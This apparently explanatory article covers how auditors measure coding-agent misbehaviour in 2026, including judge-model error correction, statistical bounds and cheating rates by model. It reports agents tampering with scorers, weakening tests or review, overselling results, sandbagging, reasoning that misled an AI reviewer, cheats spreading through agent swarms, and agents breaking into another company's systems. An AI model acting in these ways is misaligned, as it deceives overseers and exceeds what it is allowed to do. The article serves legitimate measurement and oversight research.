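For work without tests, auditors compare outputs with a written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or a rubric. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, applied two rubrics to 8,600 real coding sessions. One covers overselling, in which an agent claims more success than its own record supports, and the other covers monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens testing or review without permission. Small choices in a rubric affect the count. For example, the longer version of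 the study instructs the judge to count a misleading claim even if the agent corrects it later.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs and passed without cheating in only 26.1%. Cheated passes therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, which is the rate to use for estimating how often an agent will cheat successfully. They made up 37.1% of passes, which is the rate to use for deciding how far to trust a benchmark score.

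### Rates for current models

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table adds figures from InternetUA's Ukrainian report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

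| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

A TechRadar story of 6 December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), appears to be based on these results. Its subtitle raises the question of whether this is the end of reward hacking. The table can't show that, because it compares different models on one set of scenarios and doesn't follow any developer's models over time. Two of the models also cheated in more than half of their runs.

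An average over 25 scenarios can also hide different patterns of cheating. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, and so would a model that cheated in one run in 25 in every scenario. A buyer whose work resembles that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

In July 2026, AISI published cheating rates for an older group of models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to 茄子, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4 made 67 attempts in 475 runs and GPT-5.5 made 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

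GPT-5.4 cheated far more often in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It cheated in 50.9% of runs with its own agent software and 58.0% with a different program, OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 71.1% and 67.0% of runs, respectively. After weighting the task settings equally, the researchers found no clear difference between the two programs for either model, so the agent software probably explains little of the gap between 14.1% and 50.9%. Those two rates are not comparable, because the tasks and the definition of cheating differed too much.

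Rates in ordinary use are lower, at least for serious cases. Zhang found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1% using the same judge. The collections differed in users, projects and models, and Zhang warns against using these data to compare models because each model was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

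### Correcting for judge error

Judge models make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of departures that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

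Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs are departures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 196 of the 200 departures and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs. That makes 686 flags, or 6.86% of all outputs, of which about seven in ten are false. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.0686 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02.

A model with no departures would still have a flagged rate of 5%. Anyone comparing the raw rates, 6.9% and 5%, would conclude that the two models were fairly similar.

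When departures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the judge's specificity were really 94%, the same 6.9% would imply a true rate of 0.9%, and at 96% it would imply 3.0%. Overestimating sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity were 87% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

Auditors therefore need many confirmed examples of acceptable outputs. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is one of the larger public collections. It contains 1,014 agent runs that people reviewed and found harmless. If a judge flagged 5% of a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 3.7% to 6.3%. The corrected departure rate in the example could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.4%, before allowing for any other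 uncertainty.

METR's best judges caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 78% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In October 2026, Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* repeated the test on METR's data with old and new judge models. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A later news report, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the reward hacking figure at 98%, achieved by GPT-5, and the sandbagging range at 71% to 81%.

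The same report gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, so three flags in five would be false. That ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. With a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it implies a misbehaviour rate of about 3.3%. At the 2% rate in the worked example, there would be 5,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

Hall and Thompson conclude that such judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This is because the correction removes false alarms from the total without identifying which flags are false, which is enough for an auditor who only wants a rate.

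### When the judge's accuracy changes

The correction works only if the judge is as accurate on the audited outputs as on the labelled examples. The labelled examples themselves give good reason to doubt this. METR had only 103 natural cases of reward hacking and warns that its estimates are noisy. Most of its sandbagging cases came from models instructed to sandbag, and these may be unusually obvious. Its judges also missed a few blatant cases of reward hacking that staff found by other means.

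A judge's specificity can differ between honest successes and honest failures. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) measures false alarms on the two separately. Its standard for a good judge, set in advance, allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of honest successes and 20% of honest failures, and two models never cheat. If one model fails 10% of its tasks and the other fails 50%, their flagged rates would be 3.8% and 11%. The weaker model would appear to cheat almost three times as often.

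A judge's sensitivity depends on what it can read. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how often judges caught agents that researchers had told to cheat. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the judges caught 62% of cases when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its actions. They caught 82% when they could also see the instruction to cheat, but there would be no such instruction to see if an agent cheated unprompted.

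An agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI reviewer read more than 140,000 transcripts and missed the behaviour it was looking for, because Claude's reasoning had convinced it that the environment was simulated. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. METR had found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, although it had few cases to compare. Since the reasoning can help or hinder a judge, it is sensible to run the judge both with and without it.

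Human review can remove most false alarms. Reviewers who checked all 686 flags in the worked example would find the 196 real departures and miss only four. Those four would be much harder to find, because they are among 9,314 unflagged outputs. A random sample of 1,000 of these outputs would contain at least one of the four only about a third of the time. For severe cases, Transluce's researchers used a second model while refining their rubrics. They used it to generate an argument that the behaviour was absent and then a judgement on whether to overturn the verdict, and people reviewed the disagreements.

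People may also notice problems that an automated audit misses. When Anthropic tested its audit on three deliberately misaligned models, the automated auditor exposed only one by itself. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### When the count is zero

An audit that finds no departures has not shown that the rate is zero. If each output has a probability p of being a departure, n independent outputs contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p,

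(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.0/n.

Finding no departures in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a departure. Transluce reports a 0.0% rate of severe monitor evasion in 3,671 sessions. If that means no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.08%, or 800 severe cases in a million similar sessions. A single case would also round to 0.0%, and the true rate could then be as high as 0.13%, or 1,300 cases in a million.

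These bounds assume a perfect judge. If a judge catches only a share s of departures and flags none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/(s × n). At the 44% sensitivity that Belenky and colleagues report for actions alone, the bound is 6.8/n, more than twice the 3/n for a perfect judge.

Independence is another strong assumption. Five runs of the same scenario provide less information about other tasks than one run each of five scenarios. Agents that share work can also copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this with six frontier models in 17 preregistered experiments. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If no agent in such a network started cheating, an auditor would see 256 clean runs. Treating those runs as independent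 would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the cheating rate, far below the rate that could follow once one agent cheated.

### Severity

A departure rate counts a harmless shortcut and a deleted database equally. Estimating the loss requires a second number:

expected loss per output = departure rate × average intended value lost per departure.

By this formula, a model that departs in 0.8% of runs and loses 1,000 points each time does more harm than one that departs in 60% of runs and loses 10.

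Transluce separately reports severe cases, meaning those where the misconduct was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. This is more informative than a single total, but it still puts a flagrant lie about a trivial change in the same category as a concealed data loss.

User reports give some idea of how widely harm varies. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted into types by a language model. The site's severity ratings are negligible for 40.7% of the reports, minor for 38.1%, significant for 17.1% and severe for 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count uneventful sessions, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

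Severe incidents can also come in clusters. In August 2026, the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 reported in *美国两大顶尖AI又被曝严重风险隐患* (2026) that AISI had found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 tests of agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 occurred in ten of the tests, so 8.2% of tests contained a departure.

### Why a rate can fall while the objective stays the same

Changing the prompt can lower the rate without further training. In Kouremetis's experiment, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% under ordinary instructions to 8.5% under a prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching for published answers to probing the test system. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that drew attention to valid methods reduced GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage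 points. Anyone who uses those prompts benefits from the lower rates, but the prompts don't change a model's weights or whatever objective it has learned.

A low cheating rate for agents working alone is weak evidence about how the same model behaves in a team. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, at a rate of 94% when that cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty shared record, the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

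A new model may also be harder to judge. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. If the true departure rate stayed at 2% while a judge's sensitivity fell from 98% to 50%, the flagged rate would fall from 6.9% to 5.9%. An auditor who corrected for the judge's errors using the old sensitivity would then report that the departure rate had halved to 1.0%, when only the judge's sensitivity had changed.

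Evaluators also change their tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, advises them to pay more attention to loopholes, and closing a loophole lowers the departure rate for every model that used it. To compare rates over time, evaluators need to keep the tasks, prompts and agent software the same and measure the judge's accuracy again on each new model's outputs.

Even then, a low rate may only mean that the model expects its grader to reward good behaviour. For example, the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise, but it expected its grader to reward doing so.

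### What auditors need access to

Departure rates are common partly because they need the least access. Other measures require parts of the training process that developers usually keep private.

| Method | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Departure rates | Outputs, preferably with actions and reasoning |
| Utilities fitted to stated choices | Permission to question the model |
| Regret against a named baseline | Outputs of the system and the baseline, with stakeholders' scores |
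| Rank correlation and reward distances | Proxy scores for chosen outputs, with stakeholders' judgements |
| Changing one feature of an output | Proxy scores for rewritten outputs |
| Overoptimisation curves | Proxy scores, and outputs at several levels of optimisation |
| Reconstructing a reward from outputs | Outputs from before and after training |
| Describing a reward in words (Obj-Disco) | Proxy scores and training checkpoints |
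| Changing beliefs with synthetic documents | Permission to fine-tune |

Searches for hidden behaviour, like those in AuditBench, need only chat access at a minimum.

Analyzing outputs can be expensive even for investigators who have access to them. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million file fragments. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR still warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

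Some outside assessors had closer access by the end of the year. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

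Employee-like access could include checkpoints and reward signals, while an agreed scope might include either or neither. An assessor's report is therefore easier to interpret if it lists the materials the assessor used and those the developer withheld. The reward-seeking study also required permission to fine-tune, which is a further level of access, but it tested OpenAI's models and OpenAI was a co-author.
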